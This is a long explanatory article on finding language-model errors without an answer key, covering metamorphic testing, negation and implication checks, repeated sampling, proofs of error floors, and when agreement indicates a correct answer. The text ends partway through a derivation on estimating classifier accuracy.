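# Finding language model errors without an answer key: consistency checks and metamorphic tests

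## What can be checked without an answer key

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Researchers normally measure how often a model is wrong by giving it a benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key, and counting the wrong answers. Writing the key takes time and often requires an expert. For some questions, such as who will win next year's election or whether an unproved conjecture is true, nobody can write a key yet.

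Some errors can be found without an answer key. If a model answers "yes" to a question in one conversation and "no" to the same question in another, one of those answers is wrong, even if we don't know which. Researchers have built a family of methods that ask a model related questions and look for answers that cannot all be right. The most developed version, metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering, where testers have used it on ordinary programs since the late 1990s.

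### The oracle problem

To test a program, a tester runs it on some input and then decides whether the output is correct. Running the program is easy, but judging the output is often hard. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys what testers have tried. It defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. An answer key is an oracle, and so is a formal specification, a trusted reference program, or a human judge. The oracle problem is that for many programs nobody has one. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". People write them to find out the answer, and would have no use for them if they already knew it.

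A tester with no table of sines and no trusted calculator cannot tell whether a routine that returns 0.7660 for the sine of 50° is correct. But elementary geometry guarantees that sin(x) = sin(180° − x) for every x, so the tester can run the routine again on 130° and compare the outputs. If it returns 0.6428, at least one of the outputs is wrong, although the tester still does not know the sine of either angle. In practice, the tester allows a small difference for rounding. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) treats the sine as the prototypical case. The rule about 180° − x is a metamorphic relation, 50° is the source input, 130° is the follow-up input that the tester derives from it, and a mismatch between the outputs is a violation.

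The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). Testers usually took no further interest in a test that a program had passed. The report proposed assuming that the program still contained a fault and building new tests from the passed ones. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Nobody can check a route against every alternative in a large network, because the number of alternatives grows exponentially. But if the links run both ways, the shortest route from *a* to *c* must be as long as the shortest route from *c* to *a*. If that route passes through *b*, its length must also equal the shortest distance from *a* to *b* plus the shortest distance from *b* to *c*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu wrote a version with one faulty line, which returned a route of length 34 from *c* to *a*. Running the program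 in the opposite direction and over the separate legs exposes the fault.

*Metamorphic Testing*, a review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the correct function that connects two or more inputs. Every sine must lie between −1 and 1, but this property is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns a single input. The relation does not have to be an equation. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and a search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation.

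The same review describes how Le and colleagues tested GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run). They took a program, deleted the statements that did not run on a given input, and compiled both versions. The two versions must behave the same on that input. Checking this simple relation revealed more than 100 faults.

### One question, four kinds of check

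*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot judge. The tester needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between outputs, such that whenever P holds for some inputs, Q holds for the correct outputs, whatever those are. The tester then searches for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's outputs violate Q. One of the systems tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating it does not change who is winning, but on some such boards rotation changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

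For a language model, a much humbler example will do. The tester gives the model the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks for "true" or "false". (The capital is Canberra, but nothing that follows requires the tester to know this.)

**Rewording and reformatting.** The tester rewrites the statement as "Australia's capital city is Sydney", or turns it into a multiple-choice question, and expects the same verdict. This works only if the rewrite keeps the meaning. If the rewrite were "Sydney is Australia's leading city", a changed verdict would be a false alarm, meaning a violation with no model error behind it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) shows a genuine violation by OpenAI's GPT-4, which had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The model first answered that the matter was open,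 then, after a paraphrase, that the sentence did follow. False alarms are common. Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that about 62% of the 937 violations his group checked by hand were real errors.

**Negation.** The follow-up input is "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", and the two verdicts must differ. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama-2 70B, an older Meta model, failed this check by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The check is valid only if exactly one of the two statements is true, and it is easy to choose a pair for which this doesn't hold. For example, "All swans are white" and "All swans are not white" are both false on the natural reading of the second sentence, since some swans are white and others are black.

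**Implication.** Sydney lies in New South Wales, so a model that accepts that Sydney is Australia's capital must also accept that the capital lies in New South Wales. A model can reject the first claim and accept the second without contradiction, because another town in the state could be the capital. Fluri and colleagues apply the same logic to forecasts. Anyone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

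An implication check needs a little outside knowledge, because the tester has to be sure that one statement implies the other. For example, a tester can't assume that a country's parliament meets in its capital. This is true of Australia but not of the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam and whose parliament sits in The Hague.

**Repeated sampling.** Language models usually generate text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a tester asks "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gets "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. Sydney is the majority answer, and agreement, the share of answers that match the majority answer, is 0.7. Since only one city can be correct, at least three of the ten answers must be wrong. Contradictions can therefore give a lower bound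 on the error rate. The check requires a question with a single correct answer and a reliable way to recognise that answer in different words ("Canberra", "It's Canberra, in the ACT"). A request for a poem about Canberra meets neither condition.

Strictly speaking, repetition is not metamorphic testing, since Chen, Kuo and colleagues require different inputs. Cho and colleagues nevertheless list "no transformation" among the 191 relations they collected from the literature, and the logic is the same. Random sampling also affects the other checks. When a model changes its verdict after a rewording, one of the verdicts is still wrong, but the rewording may not be the cause, since the verdict might have changed if the tester had asked the same question again. To attribute the change to the wording, the tester has to ask each version several times.

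### What a violation proves, and what a pass does not

The four possible outcomes of the negation check show how unequal the two results are.

| "Sydney is the capital" | "Sydney is not the capital" | Violation? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | no | 0 |
| true | false | no | 2 |
| true | true | yes | 1 |
| false | false | yes | 1 |

If the relation is valid, a violation proves that the model made an error. A model with no violations could still have every answer right or every answer wrong. For example, a model that accepts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and rejects the negation is wrong both times but never contradicts itself. It can also pass the other checks by accepting a reworded version of the statement, placing the capital in New South Wales, and answering "Sydney" ten times out of ten, which gives an agreement of 1.0. A wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly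 is called a self-consistent error.

Ordinary programs can also pass a consistency check and still be wrong. In *About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*, a discussion among Fortran programmers, one contributor pointed out that a sine routine that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(x) = sin(180° − x). In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu noted a similar limit of program checkers, a related technique. A checker's rejection shows that an output is wrong, but its acceptance doesn't guarantee that the output is right.

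Fluri and colleagues mostly stick to rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer. They call this soundness. (Barr and colleagues would call it completeness, because their terms describe which outputs an oracle accepts: a complete oracle accepts everything correct, and a sound one accepts nothing else. Readers who move between the two literatures should expect the words to swap.)

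A pass is stronger evidence that a model is right when a wrong model would have been more likely to fail. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite a study of six programs in which three to six varied relations were enough, on average, to catch at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. But the researchers had planted those faults by altering the code, and a random coding error rarely preserves the symmetries of the function. A popular misconception that a model has absorbed is harder to catch, because the model can answer paraphrases, negated questions and questions about the nearest consequences consistently. The tester has to ask about something less closely related, such as where the Australian parliament meets if the misconception is that Sydney is the capital.

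### Training on a model's own answers

Agreement between samples can also be used to choose an answer, without looking for errors. In majority voting, the user asks a model the same question many times and keeps the majority answer. Barr and colleagues describe a similar practice, N-version programming, that engineers used in fault-tolerant systems. They implemented a program in several ways, ran the versions in parallel and settled any differences by vote, hoping that separate implementations would contain different mistakes. Samples from one model share everything the model has learned, so voting removes occasional slips but not misconceptions.

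A pseudo-label is an answer from a model that a developer treats as correct in training. Self-training is training on pseudo-labels or on rewards that come from the model's own outputs. For example, majority-vote test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards each sampled answer that matches the majority answer. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Researchers can keep several checkpoints to compare the model's answers to the same question before and after further training.

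Suppose the ten answers about Australia's capital go through such a loop. The majority answer is Sydney, so training rewards "Sydney". At the next checkpoint nine samples in ten are "Sydney", and later all ten are. Agreement has risen from 0.7 to 1.0, while the share of right answers has fallen from 0.3 to zero. If the first vote had gone seven to three for Canberra, the loop would have taught the model the right answer, and agreement would have risen in the same way. Nothing inside the loop distinguishes the two cases. These numbers are invented, and whether real training runs lose accuracy this way is an empirical question.

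Developers use self-training largely because they have no answer key for the questions at hand, which also makes label-free tests attractive to them. A tester can put reworded, negated and implied questions to every checkpoint without any labels. If the answers violate a valid relation, that proves at least one of them is wrong, whichever answer won the vote in self-training. Comparing checkpoints with each other is less informative. Ordinary regression testing treats the previous version of a program as correct, but a half-trained model can't be relied on in that way, so a changed answer shows only that at least one of the two checkpoints is wrong. If the developer adds the relations to the reward, the model can also learn to satisfy them by giving wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

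Researchers usually measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. If a model answers five questions, three correctly with agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrongly with agreement of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher agreement in five of them, all except 0.5 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Computing the AUROC requires an answer key, so researchers compute it on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to the rest.

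If the wrong answer with agreement of 0.7 were instead a self-consistent error, with agreement of 1.0, it would rank above all three correct answers. Only three of the six pairs would then be in the right order, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

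## Proofs: how a contradiction sets a floor under the error rate

If a model contradicts itself on a fifth of all questions, its error rate cannot be close to zero. A short proof gives the lowest possible rate, called the error floor, which depends on how many wrong answers each contradiction guarantees.

### Two samples of one answer

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) proved the basic inequality for programs that language models write. A model writes two programs for the same task, and they run both on the same input and compare the outputs. Their proof works for any question with one right answer.

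Let e be the probability that a sampled answer is wrong, and D the probability that two samples differ.

1. If two samples are both right, they are the same answer. So whenever two samples differ, at least one of them is wrong.
2. The probability that two samples differ therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one of them is wrong.
3. The probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong, which is e + e.

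So D ≤ 2e, or equivalently e ≥ D/2. If 20% of pairs of samples disagree, at least 10% of the answers are wrong. If a question has only one right answer, a model that makes no errors on it never disagrees with itself, so a tester who flags only disagreements raises no false alarms.

The true error rate can be much higher than D/2, mainly because step 2 ignores pairs where both samples give the same wrong answer. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the work, gives averages for 16 models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The mean disagreement was 0.12, so the floor was 0.06, while the mean error was 0.30.

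### The floor from the majority answer

A tester who has many sampled answers to one question can get a tighter bound on the error rate than comparing them in pairs gives. Only one answer is right, so the share of right answers cannot be larger than the agreement m, which is the share of the most frequent answer. The error rate e is therefore at least 1 − m.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. Two samples differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the floor from pairs is half of this, 0.24. The majority floor is 0.40, because 40% of the answers are wrong if Sydney is right, 60% are wrong if Canberra is right, and all are wrong if the capital is some third city.

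The majority floor, 1 − m, is never lower than the pairwise floor, D/2, and never more than twice as high. D equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of all the answers. That sum is at least m², so D ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m), and therefore D/2 ≤ 1 − m. The sum is also at most m, because no share is larger than m and the shares add up to 1, so 1 − m ≤ D.

| Shares of the different answers | Disagreement D | Pairwise floor D/2 | Majority floor 1 − m |
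|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5% | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ten answers with 10% each | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The extra samples help when a model's answers are scattered, but they add little when it nearly always gives the same answer, because the two floors are then almost equal.

These figures use the model's true shares, which a tester can only estimate. A small sample tends to overstate the share of the most frequent answer, so the estimated floor is too low on average. With two answers per question, that share is either 1 or 0.5, and the average majority floor equals the pairwise floor, which is 0.24 for the 60/40 model. Ten answers raise the average to about 0.35, and it approaches 0.40 as the number grows. This bias is harmless for someone who wants a safe lower bound, though a single unlucky sample can still give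 a floor that is too high.

Both floors apply to single answers. The 60/40 model gives a wrong answer at least 40% of the time, but its most common answer may still be right, so the floor does not apply to a majority vote over many samples.

### Negation pairs and paraphrases

If the relation is valid, a negation pair that violates it contains exactly one wrong answer, and a pair that satisfies it contains none or two. Let v be the share of pairs that violate the relation and b the share in which the model is wrong on both statements. The error rate is v/2 + b, which is at least v/2 because b cannot be negative.

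The tester can count v but not b. Suppose a model judges 200 pairs, giving 400 answers, and violates the relation on 30 pairs. At least 30 answers are wrong, or 7.5%. If the model is also wrong on both members of another 20 pairs, 70 answers are wrong, or 17.5%, but the test results are the same.

A model's error rate can equal the floor or be far above it. A model that answers "true" to everything violates every pair, so v is 100%, the floor is 50%, and its error rate is exactly 50%. Because this model meets the v/2 bound exactly, no higher floor holds in general. A model that gives the wrong verdict on every statement has no violations, so its floor is zero even though its error rate is 100%.

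The proof for paraphrases is the same as for two samples, except that the original question and the reworded one may have different error rates, e₁ and e₂. Step 3 then gives v ≤ e₁ + e₂, so the average of the two rates is at least v/2, but the tester can't tell from the proof how the errors are split between them. If the two answers contradict each other in 10% of pairs, the model might make no errors on the original questions and be wrong on 10% of the reworded ones. If the rewordings are clumsy or strange, the floor holds for a mixture of ordinary and strange questions, and a tester should not quote it for the ordinary ones alone. The same inequality sets a floor under the average error rate of two checkpoints that answer the same question differently.

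### Implication and larger groups

An implication check fails when the model accepts a statement A and rejects a statement B that follows from A. There are three possibilities. If both statements are true, the model is wrong about B. If both are false, it is wrong about A. If A is false and B is true, it is wrong about both. In every case at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the floor is again v/2.

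Here v has to be the share of violations among all pairs. Many testers prefer to count only the pairs in which the model accepted A, because the others cannot produce a violation. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) defines both rates, as global and conditional violation. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, accepts A in 200 of them and rejects B in 50 of those 200. The global rate is 5% and the conditional rate is 25%. At least 50 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, a floor of 2.5%. Half the conditional rate, 12.5%, is a valid floor only for the 400 answers in the pairs where the model accepted A. The same paper shows that an ordinary answer key also fits this scheme, because a labelled question is an implication whose first part is always true. Both violation rates then equal the usual error rate.

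Some relations link more than two questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a test suite that covers negation, implication, transitivity and mutual exclusivity. In a transitivity check, a model might agree that Ana is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl, but deny that Ana is taller than Carl. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, so the error rate within the group is at least a third. If each group has k questions and a fraction v of the groups contain a contradiction, the error rate across all groups is at least v/k.

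This is a case of a general theorem in probability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability. In any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Here the premises are "answer 1 is right" through "answer k is right", and the conclusion is "the answers satisfy the relation". The argument is valid if correct answers always satisfy the relation. The uncertainty of the conclusion is the violation rate v, and the uncertainties of the premises are the error rates of the k answers, so v ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ, and the average error rate is at least v/k.

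The floor gets weaker as the groups get larger. A violation rate of 12% gives a floor of 6% for pairs, 3% for groups of four and 1.2% for groups of ten. But a larger group also gives the model more chances to contradict itself, so the violation rate v may rise enough to compensate. In general, the sum in the theorem is the tightest possible bound. Adams showed that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the two sides equal. For example, three premises with an uncertainty of 1/11 each can leave the conclusion with an uncertainty of 3/11.

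But a tester who looks at the answers in each group can often prove more than one error. Suppose a model judges five statements, each naming a different city as *the* capital of Australia, and accepts four of them. At most one can be true, so at least three answers are wrong. In general, the minimum number of errors is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the group to satisfy the relation, because the true answers satisfy it. For ten samples of one question, seven "Sydney" and three "Canberra", that number is three, which is the majority floor. For a violated negation pair, it is one.

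Adams's refined theorem uses a similar idea. Suppose the conclusion is "p and (q or r)". It is false if p is false or if q and r are both false. Neither q nor r can make it false alone, so their uncertainties count only half. If p has an uncertainty of 1/11 and q and r have 2/11 each, the simple sum is 5/11 and the refined bound is 3/11. A violation that requires two errors is evidence of more errors than a violation that requires a single error.

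### When the floor holds

The proof applies only to questions with one right answer. If a tester asks for a prime number below ten and gets "3" six times and "7" four times, every answer is right, but the formula still gives an error rate of at least 40%. Similarly, two correct programs that return the longest word in a list can give different outputs when two words tie for longest. Valentin and colleagues therefore assume that each task has a correct program with a fixed output for every input.

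*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes alarms based on disagreement between language models that grade other models' work. If two graders disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, they cannot both be entirely right. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), such an alarm shows only that no answer key exists under which all the graders are as accurate as the user requires. This could be because a grader is bad or because the test has no correct answer key.

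For MT-Bench, human experts compared the outputs of two models and picked the better one or declared a tie. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If each comparison has a right verdict, a disagreement rate of 20% means that the experts were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. If the better output is a matter of taste, the disagreement sets no floor, but developers who use the verdicts as an answer key are then scoring models against preferences rather than correct answers.

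**The floor assumes that the relation is valid for every pair.** Suppose a tester asks 100 pairs of questions and finds 18 violations, but 10 of the pairs are invalid and the tester doesn't know which. In the worst case, all 10 are among the 18 violations and the model answered them correctly. The other 8 violations each include at least one wrong answer, so at least 8 of the 200 answers are wrong. Accounting for the invalid pairs lowers the floor from 9% to 4%.

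If w is the share of invalid pairs, the corrected floor is (v − w)/2, or zero if w is as large as v. An automatic paraphraser that produces an invalid pair one time in ten can reduce the floor to zero for a good model, whose violation rate may be below 10%. The tester has to estimate w by checking a random sample of pairs, and should err toward overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the floor too high.

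It is usually better to check the violations themselves, because pairs that pass don't raise the floor whether or not they are valid. If a person inspects the 18 violations and finds that 12 come from valid pairs, the floor is 12 wrong answers out of 200, or 6%. The person only has to decide whether the two questions in each pair are related in the intended way, which is often much easier than answering them. If 62% of the violations were real errors, as in Terragni's sample, a violation rate of 18% would give a floor of about 5.6%. But that share depends on the relations and the tool that applies them, so it can't be assumed for other tests.

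An error floor applies only to the kind of questions tested, so a floor measured on school mathematics doesn't apply to law. A search for violations, like the one Fluri and colleagues ran on a chess engine, proves that errors exist, but the share of violations among the inputs it finds doesn't measure how often violations occur on ordinary inputs. The floor also depends on the model's settings, such as the temperature setting in most models, which controls how often they pick less likely words. Answers sampled at a high temperature disagree more, and the floor they yield applies to the model at that temperature. A developer who runs the model at a temperature near zero may see a different error rate.

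### How many questions to ask

A tester who finds 18 violations in 100 pairs doesn't know that the true rate is 18%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives a number of observations that is always enough. To estimate a rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a tester needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

observations, rounded up. Here ln is the natural logarithm. Valentin and colleagues use this formula for the disagreement rate, where one observation is two new programs run on one new input. The tolerance ε is squared, so halving it takes four times as many observations. For a violation rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, ln(40) is about 3.69, and 3.69 divided by 0.005 gives 738 pairs.

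Finding out whether a model disagrees with itself at all takes far fewer pairs than estimating how often it does. If the true disagreement rate is at least ε, the probability that n independent pairs all agree is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| ε | Pairs needed to estimate the rate to within ε | Pairs needed to detect a rate of at least ε |
|---|---|---|
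| 10% | 185 | 29 |
| 5% | 738 | 59 |
| 2% | 4,612 | 149 |
| 1% | 18,445 | 299 |

All of these are for 95% confidence. Fifty-nine pairs without a disagreement are good evidence that the disagreement rate is below 5%, but no evidence that the error rate is, because the model may have given matching wrong answers.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it assumes nothing about the rate. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026), where AI agents pass items to a human assessor, Hoeffding's formula requires 473 checks on the 800 items that the agents did not pass, while an exact calculation requires 192. An exact calculation is also worth doing when violations are rare. With 1,000 pairs and a violation rate near 18%, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points, while the normal approximation gives about 2.4.

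The observations must also be independent. If a tester rewords each of 100 questions ten times, the 1,000 resulting pairs are not independent, because a model that fails on one rewording of a question is likely to fail on others. In the worst case, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent pairs. A tester can avoid this problem by using each source question once, or by treating each question and its rewordings as one observation and averaging the floors across questions.

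At any sample size, the tester has to subtract the margin of error from v before computing the floor. If the observed v is 18% with a margin of 4.3 points, the safe value is 13.7%, which gives a floor of about 6.9% for valid pairs. With w = 10%, the floor falls below 2%.

### Why there is no matching ceiling

An upper bound on the error rate would be more useful, since it could show a user that a model is good enough, but consistency alone cannot supply one. Reversing every entry in the true answer key for a set of yes-or-no negation pairs produces a key that still gives opposite answers to the two members of each pair, so it breaks no relation. The model's answers haven't changed, but every right answer now counts as wrong and every wrong answer as right, so an error rate of 10% becomes 90%. No calculation that uses only the answers and the relation can determine which key is the true one.

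Disagreement also puts an upper limit on the error rate, but that limit is never below 50%. Each violated negation pair contains one right answer, so the error rate is at most 1 − v/2. A model that always says "true" violates every pair and gets exactly half its answers right. As a model becomes more consistent, v falls and the limit rises towards 100%. The same happens with repeated samples. If a model splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, its error rate on that question is either 0.40 or 0.60, and if it always gives the same answer, its error rate is either 0 or 1.

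Chang and Zhang prove a version of this for any number of agents and any rule for combining their votes. They assume that the agents see an item only through some shared representation of it. Items that look alike to the agents then get the same pattern of votes, whatever the truth about them. If the final decision depends entirely on that representation, the votes are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%, even if more agents of the same kind are added.

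Corrada-Emmanuel works through a small case in which a grader labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". A scorecard gives the number of items that are truly "a" and the number of correct labels of each kind. Before anyone looks at the labels, there are 286 possible scorecards, but only 35 fit the grader's counts. For instance, if seven items are truly "a", the grader cannot have three correct "a" labels and one correct "b" label. Five of its "b" labels would then be on "a" items, leaving only two "a" items that it could have labeled correctly. The 35 include both the perfect scorecard and the one with no correct labels, and both remain possible even if a second grader agrees on every item.

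An upper bound on the error rate requires either right answers for a random sample of the questions or an assumption about how the model goes wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 labelled questions are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) takes the second approach and assumes that wrong answers are spread over several alternatives.

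## Proofs: when agreement is evidence of a right answer

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they concentrate on the correct one. Suppose one model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 50% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 20%, and another always answers "Sydney". Measured by the share of the most common answer, the second model has twice the agreement, but only the first model's most common answer is correct.

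Taking more samples doesn't help, because agreement settles at the probability of the model's most frequent answer, which would be the same whichever city were the capital. Agreement is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers tend to be less concentrated than right ones. This is plausible, since a model that knows the answer will repeat it and a model that is guessing may guess differently each time. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban work out how scattered the wrong answers must be before agreement proves anything, and test the analysis on charts that a program redraws in different styles.

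### When wrong answers scatter

A false majority is a majority answer that is wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban call a model's errors on a question diffuse at level L if no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers. At L = 2, for example, the most common wrong answer makes up at most half of them. If the errors are diffuse at level L, agreement above 1/L rules out a false majority.

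1. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and has a share m of all answers.
2. It makes up at most 1/L of the wrong answers, so the wrong answers together have a share of at least L × m.
3. No share can exceed 1, so L × m ≤ 1, and therefore m ≤ 1/L.

For instance, if L is 3, a wrong answer can't have 40% of the votes, because the wrong answers would then total at least 120%.

| L | Agreement that certifies the majority answer | False majority with the highest possible agreement |
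|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Sydney 100% |
| 2 | above 1/2 | Sydney 50%, Melbourne 50% |
| 3 | above 1/3 | Sydney, Melbourne and Perth with a third each |

At L = 1 the threshold is 1, which agreement cannot exceed, so agreement can never certify an answer. At L = 2, the most common answer could be right or wrong when agreement is 0.40. It is right if the split is Canberra 40%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 30%, and wrong if the split is Sydney 40%, Melbourne 40% and Canberra 20%, with the tie going to Sydney. At L = 3, agreement can reach 0.40 only if the most common answer is right. L doesn't have to be a whole number. If three quarters of the wrong answers are "Sydney", L is 4/3 and the threshold is 0.75.

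The number of possible answers limits L. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so L is always 1 and agreement can never certify anything. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers, so L is at most 3 and the threshold is at least 1/3.

### Measuring L takes an answer key

L describes the wrong answers, so calculating it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" 40% of the time, "Melbourne" 30% and "Canberra" 30%. If Canberra is the capital, the wrong answers total 70% and the most common one makes up 40%, so L is 70/40, or 1.75. If Sydney were the capital, the same answers would give an L of 60/30, or 2.

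Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on questions with known answers and applying the threshold 1/L to questions without them. This assumes that errors on the new questions are at least as diffuse as errors on the old ones, which sampling on the new questions cannot confirm. Mistakes in long multiplication may scatter over many numbers, while mistakes about capitals probably concentrate on the largest city. Changing a model's settings can also make its errors less diffuse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match. Training a model to agree with itself can also lower L, in which case a threshold measured before the training no longer holds.

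L also varies between questions, and the guarantee covers a question only if that question's own L is high enough, so a high average or median is not enough. On the chart questions, more than a quarter of the false majorities had an L of exactly 1, so no threshold would have been safe for all of them. Labelled questions can still support a weaker, statistical claim, such as that 8% of the majority answers with agreement above 0.75 were wrong. But a developer can get that number by counting the wrong answers above 0.75, without using L.

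### Small samples make agreement look too high

The certificate applies to the model's true shares, but a small sample tends to overstate the largest one. Although this bias was harmless for an error floor, here it can make an answer appear to pass the threshold when its true share does not.

Khanbayov and Kurban consider a model whose four answers have shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Two samples match with probability 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34, which gives an agreement of 1. Otherwise agreement is 0.5. Average agreement is therefore 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67, although the most common answer's true share is 0.50. With eight samples the average is still about 0.04 too high. The most common answer in a small sample is often there partly by chance, which also inflates its share.

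Suppose that L is 2 and the model never gives the right answer, but says "Sydney" half the time and "Melbourne" the other half. Its true agreement is exactly 0.5, which is too low to certify an answer. But ten samples split unevenly about 75% of the time, and any uneven split puts the measured agreement above 0.5. A tester who trusted the threshold would accept a wrong answer in those cases. To keep the risk below 5% in this worst case, the tester must require at least nine of ten samples to match, or at least 61 of 100.

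An unbiased alternative is to compare every pair of samples and report the share of pairs that match. With seven "Sydney" and three "Canberra", 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. At any sample size, the average of this share is the probability that two samples match, which is 1 minus the disagreement rate D. That probability is 0.34 in the example with four answers.

The match probability is a different quantity from agreement, so a tester can't compare the two directly. The true share of the most frequent answer lies between the match probability and its square root, here between 0.34 and 0.58, by the inequalities behind the majority floor. A match probability above 1/L is therefore also enough to certify the majority answer. The statistic is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but its value from a single small sample can still be far off.

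### Agreement as a ranking

A developer might give up on guarantees and use agreement only to decide which answers a person should check first. The relevant measure is then the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right majority has higher agreement than a randomly chosen false majority, with ties counting as half.

If concentration is independent of correctness, right and false majorities have the same distribution of agreement. Suppose that in both groups 50% of the questions have an agreement of 1.0, 30% have 0.8 and 20% have 0.6. A randomly chosen right majority and false majority tie with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the right one has the higher agreement with probability 0.62 / 2 = 0.31. The AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 0.31 + 0.19 = 0.5, the same as for a random order.

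A model whose majority answer is right on 95% of questions can still have an AUROC of 0.5, if agreement is as high on its few wrong majority answers as on its right ones. Its answers are reliable, but agreement doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. If agreement is higher on the wrong answers, the AUROC falls below 0.5, and a reviewer who starts with the low-agreement answers does worse than one who picks at random.

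### Estimating accuracy from several classifiers

Statisticians were estimating error rates without an answer key long before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where different observers may record different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rate from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

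Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a version that fits on a page. Several classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong together with probability e₁₂, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

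The tester can observe a₁₂ but none of the terms on the right. Now assume that the classifiers make independent errors, so that e₁₂ = e₁ × e₂. The equation then becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

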